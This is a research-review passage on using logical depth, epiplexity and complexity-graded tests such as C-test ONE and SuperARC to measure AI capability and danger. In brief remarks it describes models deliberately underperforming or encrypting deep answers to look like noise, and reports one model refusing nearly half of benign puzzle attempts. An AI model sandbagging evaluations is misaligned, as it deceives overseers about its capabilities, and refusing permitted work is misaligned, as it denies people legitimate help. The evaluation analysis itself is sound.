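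But the range of times was small. The slowest image took only 2.46 times as long as the fastest, while the largest compressed file was about 160 times the size of the smallest. The researchers had also chosen the images by hand and judged the ranking against their own sense of which were complex.

A deeper problem is that PNG decompression is always quick. PNG compresses images using repeated patterns and similarities between neighbouring pixels, and it cannot store an instruction such as "compute the digits of pi". The method can therefore miss structure that takes a long computation to unfold, which is what depth is supposed to detect. Zenil and colleagues call decompression time a lower bound on depth, but an inefficient decompressor can take longer than the fastest near-shortest program, so the bound isn't guaranteed. They also left out the significance parameter and acknowledge that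 a few extra bits might allow faster decompression.

Another approach is to run every small program. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*, used Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape. About 26.6 trillion such machines are possible with five internal states and two symbols. Symmetries and other shortcuts let the researchers run only 9.7 trillion of them, each for at most 500 steps. To estimate depth, they sampled about 2.8 trillion machines and recorded, for each string, the shortest running time among the smallest machines that produced it. This gave estimates for 99,584 strings.

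These strings are very short, averaging only 17 symbols even in the group that needed the largest machines. The string 0011110001011 had the highest complexity in the study, about 39 bits, but a machine produced it in 29 steps. A 41-symbol string that repeats "10" twenty times and ends in 1 had a lower complexity than most, about 33 bits, but took 441 steps. Across all the strings, the correlation between depth and complexity was 0.41, which fell to −0.06 once the researchers controlled for length. They take this as confirmation of the theory's prediction that the two measures are independent.

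The second example casts doubt on that reading. Repeating "10" twenty times gives a highly orderly string, which should be shallow, yet only 710 strings took longer. A five-state machine probably has too few states to include a counter, so it has to move back and forth along the tape to know when to stop. A slightly larger program could print the string almost directly. If so, the estimate reflects the machines' small size much more than the string itself.

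The 500-step limit is also a problem for a study of depth because it excludes the rare slow machines, which are the most likely to produce deep strings. One five-state machine, already known at the time, runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting. The limit hardly affects the complexity estimates, which are based on how often each string appears, because in a check on 12.3 billion random machines, only 50 halted between 500 and 5,000 steps.

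Neither method can handle an AI model or its transcripts, because no exhaustive search could reach objects that large. The number of machines with n states is (4n + 2)^(2n), so going from five states to six multiplies the number by about 3,600. One page of text contains about 24,000 bits, and a model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each contains 16 trillion.

A decompressor can process files that large, but the time it takes is a poor measure of their depth. For example, a short program can output the weights of the self-taught chess system from the first section, but no ordinary compressor would find that program. A language model would compress transcripts much further than an ordinary compressor, but decompression would take one pass through the model for every token, whether the text was a proof or a shopping list, so the time would mostly depend on the text's length.

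*Feasible Depth* defines two versions of logical depth that limit computation. One replaces the universal computer with much weaker machines, and the other allows only programs that run in polynomial time. The paper proves a slow growth law for both, but its results concern infinite sequences, so they don't give a depth value for any particular transcript.

### Depth as a sign of capability

If someone solved the estimation problem, depth would have one advantage in that a system cannot fake a high value. Under the slow growth law, a deep output means that somebody or something did a lot of computing or was extraordinarily lucky.

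An evaluator could use this by multiplying two random 400-digit primes and asking a model for the smaller factor. The factor takes about 1,300 bits to write out but has a very short description given the product, and every known method would take far too long to compute it from that description. So on present knowledge the factor is deep relative to the product, and the model can't have memorised it, because the number is new. A correct answer would mean either that the model had done a vast computation or that factoring is easier than anyone thought, and both would be worth knowing. But a new question with a checkable answer is an ordinary benchmark item. The theory of depth helps explain why the question is a good one, but the evaluator doesn't have to measure depth to use it.

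Measuring the depth of outputs without this kind of control would be much less informative, because depth is a property of the output, not of the system that printed it. For example, a ten-line script that can do nothing but print a chess endgame table from a disk still produces a deep output.

Measuring depth relative to the training data removes the credit for copying, but a threshold based on relative depth could pass a model that had memorised thousands of working exploits. Consider an exploit 300 characters long, which is about 2,400 bits. It may be very deep relative to the source code of the server it attacks. A short program could try every possible input until one gave it control of the server, but the search would never finish, and any fast program might have to contain most of the exploit. If the exploit appears somewhere in 100 trillion characters of training data, however, about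 47 bits are enough to specify where it starts. It is therefore shallow relative to that data, even though it will still work on any unpatched server.

Useless objects can also be deep. A complete endgame table for an arbitrary board game that nobody will ever play might be as deep as the one for chess. Similarly, training a model on meaningless data can take as long as training it on good data, and the resulting weights could be just as deep, although the model has learned nothing of value.

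Low depth is no more reassuring than a low benchmark score. A model can deliberately give a shallow answer, or encrypt a deep one so that it looks like noise. A dangerous answer can also be too short to preserve much evidence of the computation behind it. For example, the answer to a yes-or-no question is a single bit, which is shallow even if it took a year to compute.

The best theoretical case for depth concerns tasks. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* considers the task of finding values that make a logical formula true. Antunes and colleagues show how to find a solution if at least one has low depth, and the converse holds under a standard hardness assumption. This supports using a solution's depth to measure how hard it is to find, so depth might be a principled measure of how difficult a vulnerability is. But the result describes how difficulty grows with the size of the formula,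 and doesn't give a figure for a particular server. METR's human working times are a much cruder measure of difficulty, but people can collect them in practice.

Two other ideas of Bennett's come closer to describing a capable system. Bennett calls an object *wise* if it is deep and makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects shallow. A trained model that could quickly produce many hard proofs or exploits would fit this description, unlike a disk holding a single useless table. An *ambitious* object sets off a long computation when a computer runs it, but contains no evidence that the computation has already happened. One example is a short search program, which may be shallow and still become dangerous on a large enough computer, so a system doesn't have to be deep to be capable.

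Wisdom looks like the better indicator of danger, but the measure depends on which family of objects counts as interesting. For a cyber threshold, the family would presumably be working exploits against important software. Evaluators would have to choose example exploits and measure how quickly the model produced them, which is also a benchmark, but with a limit on computation.

### Applications to neural networks

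Recent work on depth and AI has been almost entirely theoretical. In *Information Physics of Intelligence*, Xu and Li (2025) ask when a system should store an answer and when it should compute it as needed. They define derivation entropy, which combines storage requirements with the work of computing a result, and derive a threshold that separates cases where retrieval uses less energy from cases where computing does. They offer this as an explanation for the efficiency of generative models. The argument relies on physical lower limits on the energy needed to process a bit. Today's chips use thousands of times more than that, so the result is weak evidence about how any current model divides its work between memory and computation.

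Qiu, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric*, develop a related idea for databases that answer logical queries. Derivation depth is the reasoning effort that remains once a chosen set of facts is available. Storing the answer to a query reduces that effort, and they work out how often people must ask the query before storing the answer is worth the space. They compare derivation depth with Bennett's logical depth only under explicit assumptions, and say that derivation depth does not generally equal running time.

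The framework also needs a finite list of stored facts and a procedure that can always decide whether something follows from them. Such procedures exist for propositional logic and for simple database rules, but not for first-order logic in general. Language models appear in the paper only as motivation. A language model's knowledge is spread across its weights, and nobody has a complete list of it, so there is no agreed starting point for counting the steps.

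Dehghani describes neural methods, such as autoencoders, as practical approximations to classical measures of complexity. An autoencoder is a network that compresses data into a short code and then reconstructs it. This approach may be reasonable for measures based on description length, but it doesn't work for depth, because a standard autoencoder does the same amount of computation to reconstruct every input of a given size.

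Sunehag measures depth relative to what a system has already stored, which comes closest to describing the system itself. An answer that is deep for a chess engine starting from the rules is shallow for the same engine with an endgame table. In principle, this deals with the script that prints a table from a disk. However, the framework consists of definitions and proofs, and Sunehag does not use it to calculate the depth of any language model's output.

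## Effective complexity, sophistication and epiplexity

Logical depth measures how long it takes to compute an object from a short description. Effective complexity, sophistication and epiplexity measure how much of the description is structure rather than noise.

### Descriptions in two parts

Suppose someone flips a coin 500 times and writes each result twice, giving a 1,000-bit string that might begin 11000011. We can describe the string by specifying a set that contains it, "all 1,000-bit strings of doubled bits", and then saying which member it is. If a program listing the set takes 50 bits, the full description takes 550, because the set has 2^500 members and picking one takes another 500 bits. The 50 bits describe the string's structure, and the other 500 record the coin flips.

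Other sets split the description differently. Specifying the set of all 1,000-bit strings might take only 20 bits, but picking our string from it takes another 1,000, so the total is far longer than necessary. The set that contains only our string needs no bits for picking, but specifying it takes 550, because the program has to include the coin flips. That total is as short as before, but the noise now counts as structure. To avoid both problems, we consider only descriptions whose total is close to the shortest possible and choose the one with the smallest structure part, which here is 50 bits.

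*Sophistication*, which Moshe Koppel defined, is the size of that structure part. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, give the formula as

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }

Here S is a finite set of strings, K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists its members and halts, |S| is the number of members, and c is the number of extra bits allowed.

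The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed *effective complexity*, which uses probability distributions instead of sets. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made the definition precise:

EC(x) = min { K(E) : x is typical of E and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ }

E is a distribution, H(E) is its entropy (roughly the average number of bits needed to pick an outcome), and Δ plays the role of c. A string is typical of E if its probability isn't much below 2^(−H(E)). For the doubled coin flips, E is the distribution produced by flipping 500 fair coins and writing each result twice. Its entropy is 500 bits and every string it can produce has probability 2^(−500), so the doubled string is typical. Ay and colleagues showed that sets can almost always replace distributions in this definition, so the two measures are very similar.

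Both measures correct the main fault of Kolmogorov complexity, which is that it is highest for noise. Ay and colleagues proved that an incompressible string of n bits has an effective complexity of at most about log₂ n. For a million coin flips, that is around 20 bits, roughly the number needed to state the string's length.

### Complex strings that nobody can exhibit

Some strings have a sophistication close to their full length, and Ay and colleagues proved the same for effective complexity. But nobody can prove that a particular string has such high sophistication. A string's sophistication cannot exceed its Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant, so proving that its sophistication is high would also prove that its Kolmogorov complexity is high, and Chaitin's theorem rules out such proofs above a certain ceiling. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts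 this ceiling at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, while frontier AI models contain terabytes of information.

We can't generate a sophisticated string by running a simple random process either. Aaronson and colleagues consider any short program that uses coin flips. Its output almost always belongs to the set of outputs that the program produces with about the same probability. That set has a short description, so the output has low sophistication, even if it looks intricate. The weights of the self-taught chess system from the first section also have low sophistication, because their Kolmogorov complexity is low.

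Ay and colleagues also proved that any string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold has an astronomically large logical depth. Below the threshold, the depth can be arbitrarily small. A deep string can still have low effective complexity. A chess endgame table, for example, appears to be deep, but its effective complexity is low because it has low Kolmogorov complexity. By the slow growth law, a training run of realistic length is very unlikely to produce weights above the threshold unless it starts from something already that deep. These measures would therefore probably be low for every AI model, whether or not it is dangerous.

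The values also depend on choices the observer makes. Slightly increasing c, the number of extra bits allowed, can reduce a string's sophistication from nearly its full length to almost nothing. One fix is to add c to the score and take the minimum over all values of c. For effective complexity, the observer can also require the distribution to account for features that seem important. Ay and colleagues imagine a scientist who wants theories of the universe to explain why a physical constant, the fine-structure constant, is about 1/137. That scientist will tend to find a higher effective complexity than a colleague who regards the value as an accident.

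### Coffee and cream

Aaronson and colleagues tried to measure structure in a simulation of cream mixing into coffee. They expected complexity to rise and then fall, since separate layers and a uniform mixture are both easy to describe, while the swirls in between are not.

The simulation starts with a square grid whose top half is cream and bottom half is coffee. In one version, each step swaps a random pair of neighbouring particles of different kinds. In the other, each cream particle independently moves one cell in a random direction at every step, and any number can share a cell.

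The researchers first tried an algorithm that estimates sophistication directly, but its output was noisy and showed no clear trend. They then blurred the image to remove the noise, replacing each cell with the average of a small square around it and sorting the averages into three levels: mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. They used the gzip-compressed size of the blurred image to estimate complexity and that of the original image to estimate entropy.

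Entropy increased as the liquids mixed, while complexity rose and then fell in both versions. Peak complexity grew in proportion to the width of the grid, and the time to reach it grew with the square of the width.

The rise in the version without interactions was an artefact. When cream fades smoothly into coffee, some row of the blurred image has averages close to the boundary between two levels. Tiny random differences then push neighbouring cells to opposite sides of the boundary, and the resulting speckles enlarge the compressed file. To correct for this, the researchers used seven levels instead of three, and changed any cell within one level of its row's most common value to that value. After the correction, the curve for the swapping version still rose and fell, but the curve for the version without interactions flattened to a lower value. This matches their proof that, without interactions,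 the blurred image of an n × n grid after t steps almost always needs only about log₂ n + log₂ t bits, plus a constant. For a grid 100 cells wide after 10,000 steps, that is about 20 bits plus the constant.

The researchers could catch this error because they knew roughly what the image should look like and had a proof to check it against. An evaluator would have no such expectation or proof for a model's weights. Blurring also works only if small details don't matter. They don't matter for coffee, but one wrong character can stop an exploit from working.

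### Why the observer's computing power matters

Finzi and colleagues argue that the older measures fail for AI because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. A pseudorandom generator, for example, can stretch a 256-bit seed into a billion bits that no known efficient test can tell apart from coin flips. The output is simple to an observer who can try all 2^256 seeds, but looks like noise to any real observer. In chess, an observer with unlimited computation needs only the rules and an exhaustive search. A limited observer has to learn openings, tactics and the relative values of the pieces, and a network needs megabytes of weights to store them.

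Simply adding a time limit to sophistication doesn't work, because the structure part could then be equally tiny for every string. It could always be a small program that runs whatever code it receives and stops at the time limit, with everything specific to the string in the noise part.

*Epiplexity*, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, avoids this by measuring a source of data instead of a single string. Let X be a random dataset from the source. Consider every program P that can, within T steps, both generate a dataset and calculate the probability of any given one. Let P* be the program that minimises

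|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using P*, and it measures the information that looks random to this observer.

Coin flips have an epiplexity close to zero, because a very short program can assign every outcome the same probability. Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a pseudorandom generator also has almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time, while its time-bounded entropy is nearly its full length. They also showed that sources of unbounded epiplexity exist under standard cryptographic assumptions. But the proof only guarantees that epiplexity grows with the logarithm of the data's length,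 so the evidence for large values comes from experiments.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

No one can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search over neural networks instead. The size of a network's weight file would greatly overstate what it has learned, since a model with billions of parameters trained on a few examples has learned very little. They therefore estimate how much information the network absorbed during training:

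|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)]

Z_i is the i-th piece of training data, P_i is the model just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the final model. The sum is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 4 bits per token to 2 over a billion tokens, this area is a triangle of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The area is small for coin flips, where the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, where it falls almost at once.

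One training run isn't enough, because the definition requires the best program within the time limit. The researchers train models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and choose the run with the shortest total description among those that fit the compute budget. Imperfect tuning and considering only one type of network therefore introduce some error.

This loss-curve method is only a heuristic. It subtracts one description length from another, and because each is known only as an upper bound, the difference may be too high or too low. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a more rigorous method, called requential coding. A student model generates candidate training data, and a teacher model, usually trained on real data, chooses which to use. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate the candidates, so a list of the teacher's choices is enough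 to rebuild the student. The length of this list, which is short when the two models agree, is the estimate of how much the student has learned.

Finzi and colleagues found that requential coding usually takes 2 to 10 times as long as the loss-curve method, and that the loss-curve method typically gives estimates several times larger. The two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order, especially datasets of the same kind, but they aren't guaranteed to.

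### Experiments on artificial and natural data

Finzi and colleagues first tested epiplexity on cellular automata, rows of cells that are either 0 or 1. A fixed rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead, and estimated epiplexity for datasets of 100 million tokens. Rule 15 produces a simple pattern, which the models learned quickly, so its epiplexity and entropy were both low. The models made no progress on rule 30, so its entropy was high and it had almost no epiplexity. They kept improving slowly on rule 54, which had high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short and take the same computation to run, so neither program length nor running time would have distinguished them.

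Another experiment showed that a model can learn more than was in the process that generated its data. The researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting bits from the model. The generating program only had to delete those bits, but the model had to work out what they might have been. As the number of hidden bits rose, epiplexity increased and the compute needed to learn the task grew exponentially.

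More computing power can also lower epiplexity. When models had to predict the state of rule 54 after 64 steps, those with little compute learned more of the patterns that tend to appear as their budget grew. Above a certain budget, the best approach was to write out intermediate states and apply the rule repeatedly, which takes a much shorter program. Epiplexity then dropped abruptly, even though predictions improved. The researchers expect this to be uncommon with natural data, where models can't feasibly find such a short solution.

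They trained models with up to 160 million parameters on natural data (web text, chess games and small images), with a compute budget of 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. Images contained the most total information but had the lowest epiplexity, because over 99% of that information was random. Qiu and colleagues also found more learnable structure in text than in images, and very little in random or repetitive strings.

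Finzi and colleagues also used published scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and amount of data, to derive a formula for larger datasets. For a trillion tokens and unlimited compute, it gives about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) of structure in text and about 5 billion bits in images of 32 by 32 pixels. The gap between text and images is large, but the exact figures deserve little weight because they come from extrapolating the scaling laws and rely on the loss-curve method.

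### Evidence that epiplexity predicts transfer

Finzi and colleagues tested whether higher epiplexity goes with more transferable skills by training models on chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to work out how the game might have reached it. The position-first format had higher epiplexity, although its data was harder to predict. The researchers then fine-tuned models with 10 million parameters on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. Models trained on the two formats did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the position-first model was significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

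They also re-examined an earlier study of Adaptive Data Optimization, a method that favours training data on which loss is falling fastest. That study trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens. The method did better than ordinary sampling on a set of seven other tasks, and the data it selected had higher epiplexity. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the method comes close to directly maximising the loss-curve estimate of epiplexity.

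Both results point in the predicted direction, but each compares only two ways of presenting or choosing data. The finding that text has more epiplexity than images fits the wider usefulness of text for pretraining, but researchers already knew that text was more useful. A stronger test would be to estimate epiplexity for many datasets and predict, before any evaluation, which would produce the most transferable skills. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

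### What the measures would say about danger

Sophistication and effective complexity barely track danger. A harmless file can be far larger and more intricate than a 2,400-bit exploit, whose sophistication can't be much above 2,400 bits.

The length of a model's requential code is at least measurable, but it would be a poor capability score. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models could reach the same loss with a shorter code, because they learn more from each example. A threshold based on code length could therefore flag a small model and miss a larger one that predicts text equally well.

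Epiplexity has a better chance of identifying training data that teaches transferable skills. It could be particularly useful for synthetic data and self-play. The chess and cellular automaton experiments show why classical information theory is misleading when it suggests that a model can't gain anything from such data beyond what the generating program contains. Epiplexity could also reveal differences that pretraining loss misses, since two models can have the same loss after learning very different amounts of structure.

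However, epiplexity doesn't depend on what the structure is about. A dataset of chess games and a dataset of working exploits could have the same epiplexity. A developer would still need to judge which datasets could teach dangerous skills before using epiplexity to estimate how much a model could learn from them.

Epiplexity also generally grows with the amount of data, so it may miss dangerous capabilities learned from small datasets. For example, a model that already understands programming and computer networks might learn from a few thousand examples to combine that knowledge into attacks. The examples could make the model much more dangerous even if they contain little structure that is new to it. Finzi and colleagues define a version of epiplexity that takes an existing model as its starting point, but they leave its use for future work. That version would be more relevant here than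 the ordinary one, but it could still give a low value.

Epiplexity is also limited as a warning by when it can be measured. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that, with measures of learning progress, developers find out how much a system can learn from data only after spending the compute on training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither way of estimating epiplexity naturally provides a low-compute signal for each batch of data.

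Developers could run small pilot experiments first. Herrmann and Schmidhuber proved that the chance of another jump in compression falls exponentially as the gap since the last one grows, which gives this approach some theoretical support. They confirmed the trend in three simple computing systems, which are very different from language models. But a pilot might have missed the difference in the chess experiment, because the two formats had about the same epiplexity at low compute.

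Finzi and colleagues didn't test whether epiplexity predicts skill at cyberattacks or biological work. Their transfer experiments also didn't cover reinforcement learning, which now contributes much of what frontier models can do. To test the link to cybersecurity directly, researchers could train copies of one model on different datasets of equal size and check whether the copies trained on higher-epiplexity data get further through attacks on test networks.

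## Tests whose questions are graded by algorithmic complexity

The measures discussed so far apply to outputs, weights or training data. Some researchers have kept the benchmark format and used complexity to set the difficulty of each question. On an ordinary benchmark, evaluators judge a question's difficulty by who gets it right, so they can't grade one that nobody has solved. A grade calculated from complexity would exist before the first attempt and wouldn't change as models improve.

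### Levin complexity and the C-test

The grades come from a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that Leonid Levin introduced in the 1970s. *Levin complexity* adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ T(p) : U(p) = x }

The symbols mean the same as in the definition of logical depth. If a 20-bit program outputs x in 1,024 steps, then x has a Levin complexity (Kt) of at most 30 bits. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, because the search can abandon any program that runs too long to be the minimum.

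The sum measures how long it would take to find the program without any clues. Levin described a search that tries every program and gives the shorter ones more time. According to *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), this search finds the program within about 2^|p| × T(p) steps. In the example that is 2^30, or about a billion steps, and each extra bit doubles the number.

Levin complexity includes running time only as a logarithm, so even a long computation adds little to it. The simple method for computing a million digits of pi takes about a trillion steps, which adds only 40 bits. Levin complexity is therefore much closer to Kolmogorov complexity than to logical depth and, like Kolmogorov complexity, is highest for noise.

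In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Levin complexity to build the *C-test*, a set of letter series like those in IQ tests. They searched through the programs of a very simple computer for the ones that generate each series. In one item, the series a, b, c, a continues with b. If the best program for cycling through three letters is 8 bits long and runs for 16 steps, the item's difficulty is 8 + log₂ 16 = 12.

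The designers also required that no program of similar length predict a different next letter. The series a, b, b, c, c fails this check because the rule "the nth letter n times" predicts another c, while the rule "one a, then two of each later letter" predicts d. This requirement also keeps noise out of the test, because the best program for a noisy series more or less lists the letters, and an equally short program could list a different one next.

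Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, gives the scoring rule:

score = Σ h^e × (share of series solved at difficulty h)

The sum covers all difficulty levels, and the exponent e sets how much more the harder ones count. If e is 0, every level counts equally, so someone who solves everything up to difficulty 14 scores twice as much as someone who solves everything up to 7. In preliminary experiments, people's success was related to the calculated difficulty and to their results on ordinary IQ tests.

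*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) described the C-test as the only formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test, but noted the criticism that its problems are passive, since the test-taker predicts a letter and never has to act.

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) points out that the grades also depend on the reference machine used to calculate length and complexity. C-test series are short enough for the choice of machine to matter.

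### A C-test for language models

In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo published a new version, C-test ONE, which uses a language model as the reference machine. A program is now a description in ordinary English, such as "chemical elements". Its length is −log₂ of the probability that the reference model generates those words after seeing the start of the series. A question's difficulty is this length plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model generates to work out the answer.

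For example, the series H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N consists of the first letters of the chemical symbols, in order. If the hint "chemical elements" adds 25 bits and the 1,024 tokens the model then generates add 10, the difficulty is 35 bits. The easiest series need no hint, so their grades of about 8 to 13 bits come entirely from the token count.

Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 151 series. The main reference model was Qwen3-14B, which is small enough to run on one modest graphics card. Hernández-Orallo removed the series that were inconsistent, ambiguous or impossible for Qwen3-14B to continue even with a description, which left 51. Twelve models then had to give the next five terms of each, with no credit for a partly correct answer.

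Difficulty and success had a correlation of −0.79. A weak model had therefore graded the difficulty of questions for much stronger models, including some questions that the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. This is an advantage over METR's tasks, which need expensive human attempts to calibrate.

However, the theory may explain only part of this result, because the number of characters in the original description of each series predicted success nearly as well, with a correlation of −0.68. Levin complexity outperformed the character count more clearly on the harder half of the series, where its correlation with the success of the six strongest models was −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the character count.

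Hernández-Orallo also found a correlation of 0.76 between the models' abilities on the test and their ECI scores, across ten models. With so few models, the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.94, and agreement with the index is not evidence about danger.

Some problems with ordinary benchmarks also remain. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 attempts, possibly because its safety filters misclassified the cryptic series as attempts to bypass them. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a setup that passes refused requests to another model, which supplied about two fifths of the answers behind Fable's published score. A model could also fail these questions on purpose, as on any other test.

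A threshold in bits would have to specify the reference machine. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as the reference machine, the models' measured abilities were about 1.46 times as high, although their ranking barely changed. Qwen3-8B was also too weak to certify most of the hard series, and its grades had a correlation of only −0.27 with GPT-5.6 Sol's success.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

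François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) uses algorithmic information differently. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so a system that becomes good at chess after ten games is more intelligent than one that needs ten million. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and training histories, the formula for a system that reaches a given level of skill is

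intelligence ∝ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

All three quantities are fractions of the Kolmogorov complexity of a solution to the task. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction not supplied by the shortest program that does best on the training examples. Priors are the fraction supplied by the system's initial knowledge, and experience is the fraction the system gains from training.

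Suppose the solution takes 1,000 bits and the shortest training program leaves 400 of them unexplained, so generalisation difficulty is 0.4. A system that reaches the required skill with priors and experience of 0.1 each has a ratio of 0.4/0.2, or 2. A system that needs 0.3 of each has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The first counts as three times as intelligent on this task, although both perform it equally well.

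Nobody can compute these fractions, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. In Chollet's practical test, ARC, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then has to apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to need only basic prior knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count.

Hernández-Orallo argues that ARC does not use the formal theory. People designed most of the puzzles by hand and set their difficulty by how well humans do. The score is the share of puzzles solved, with nothing subtracted for priors or experience. A system that has practised on millions of similar puzzles gets the same credit as one that has never seen any, although Chollet's definition would rate the practised system much lower.

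The ARC tests have not stayed hard for AI models for long. In May 2025, Bouchard reported in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* that the average person scored 60% on this second version, and that at least two people had solved every task within two attempts. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

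The third version replaced static puzzles with interactive environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, reported that people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, according to the same Mowshowitz post, Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Astra therefore looks more capable than Fable 5.2 only when it uses the adapted setup.

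Software built around a model can also raise its score. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from Poetiq that has GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, then runs the program, corrects its errors and combines several attempts. This is a legitimate way to solve the puzzles, but it makes the score a poor measure of how efficiently the model itself learns.

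ARC was never graded by complexity, so its record doesn't show how long a test graded that way would last. C-test ONE can generate harder series on demand, but it is too new to have a record.

### Finding short programs for data

Other tests give a model some data and ask for a short program that outputs it. The length of any such program is an upper bound on the data's Kolmogorov complexity. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses short sequences of bytes from audio recordings, Wikipedia text and human DNA, as well as artificial sequences generated from simple operations such as counting, repeating and reversing. In one example, a 320-bit program in the paper's own small programming language outputs a 592-bit sequence, partly by using a single instruction to replace a run of numbers that increase by three.

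GPT-4o wrote a correct program for 45% of the artificial sequences and for 36% to 84% of the real ones, depending on the type of data. Llama-3.1-405B did so for 33% of the artificial sequences and 7% to 36% of the real ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before answering, did about as well as GPT-4o. Even the correct programs were larger on average than a gzip-compressed copy of the data.

A program that just prints the sequence is always correct, so a model could get 100% for accuracy by copying carefully. Yoran and colleagues checked a sample of correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, and over 95% of those for real data repeated the input in some form, compared with 20% of those for artificial data. Many wrong answers came from slips such as repeating a number too many times. The accuracy scores therefore measure careful copying at least as much as the ability to find patterns.

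High scores can be just as misleading. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a million artificial examples, got 92.5% of new artificial sequences right, with programs 56% of the size of the gzip version. It got at most 0.1% of the real sequences right.

IQ tests have a similar weakness. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) discuss a program that answered IQ questions by covering a few common formats, in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues explain in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* that IQ tests measure narrow abilities on the assumption that these reflect broad ones, and that this assumption may not hold outside humans.

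*SuperARC* comes from a team led by Hector Zenil, who also worked on the image and Turing-machine experiments described earlier. According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), the team tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and other models. The models had to find the rules behind sequences, and to predict and generate short sequences. Most answers simply printed the sequence, and newer versions occasionally did worse than older ones.

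SuperARC is also the test discussed in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, a 2026 Nautilus interview with Zenil under a headline about newer models being less smart than older ones. Nautilus doesn't name the test, but describes it as work by Zenil's team published in *Nature Communications*, where SuperARC appeared. Zenil attributes the decline to developers optimising their models for tests based on human intelligence.

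Hernández-Orallo criticises SuperARC for using a fixed set of mostly binary sequences and for not ruling out rival continuations. For a short sequence, a program that just prints the digits may also be close to the best answer. A Python command that prints 20 binary digits is only 29 characters long, and few rules written in Python are shorter, so a model that prints the sequence may have missed a pattern, or there may have been none worth describing.

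### Low scores from models that solve open problems

Nautilus reports that an amateur had recently used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a mathematical question open for about 60 years. The model supplied the main logical step, and mathematicians verified it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such models can only patch together what they have seen before.

Zenil responds that the systems behind recent mathematical results are no longer pure language models, because developers have connected them to symbolic systems that follow explicit rules. If so, a low SuperARC score may reveal a real limit of the language model on its own. But a safety threshold has to cover the finished system, including its tools, because an attacker can exploit a flaw regardless of which component found it.

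The decline in newer models on SuperARC also seems to depend on the test's design rather than on algorithmic complexity itself. C-test ONE is based on the same theory, but models with higher ECI rankings tend to do better on it. A major difference is that general knowledge can help on C-test ONE, while SuperARC treats it as contamination. C-test ONE's approach makes more sense for measuring danger because real attacks rely heavily on knowledge of existing software.

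The skill SuperARC targets may still matter in some attacks, such as those that require inferring the rules of an undocumented file format from its bytes. However, a low score would be weak evidence that a model can't help with hacking. In the same interview, Zenil says that AI systems can now hack other systems and that things are getting "a little bit scary".

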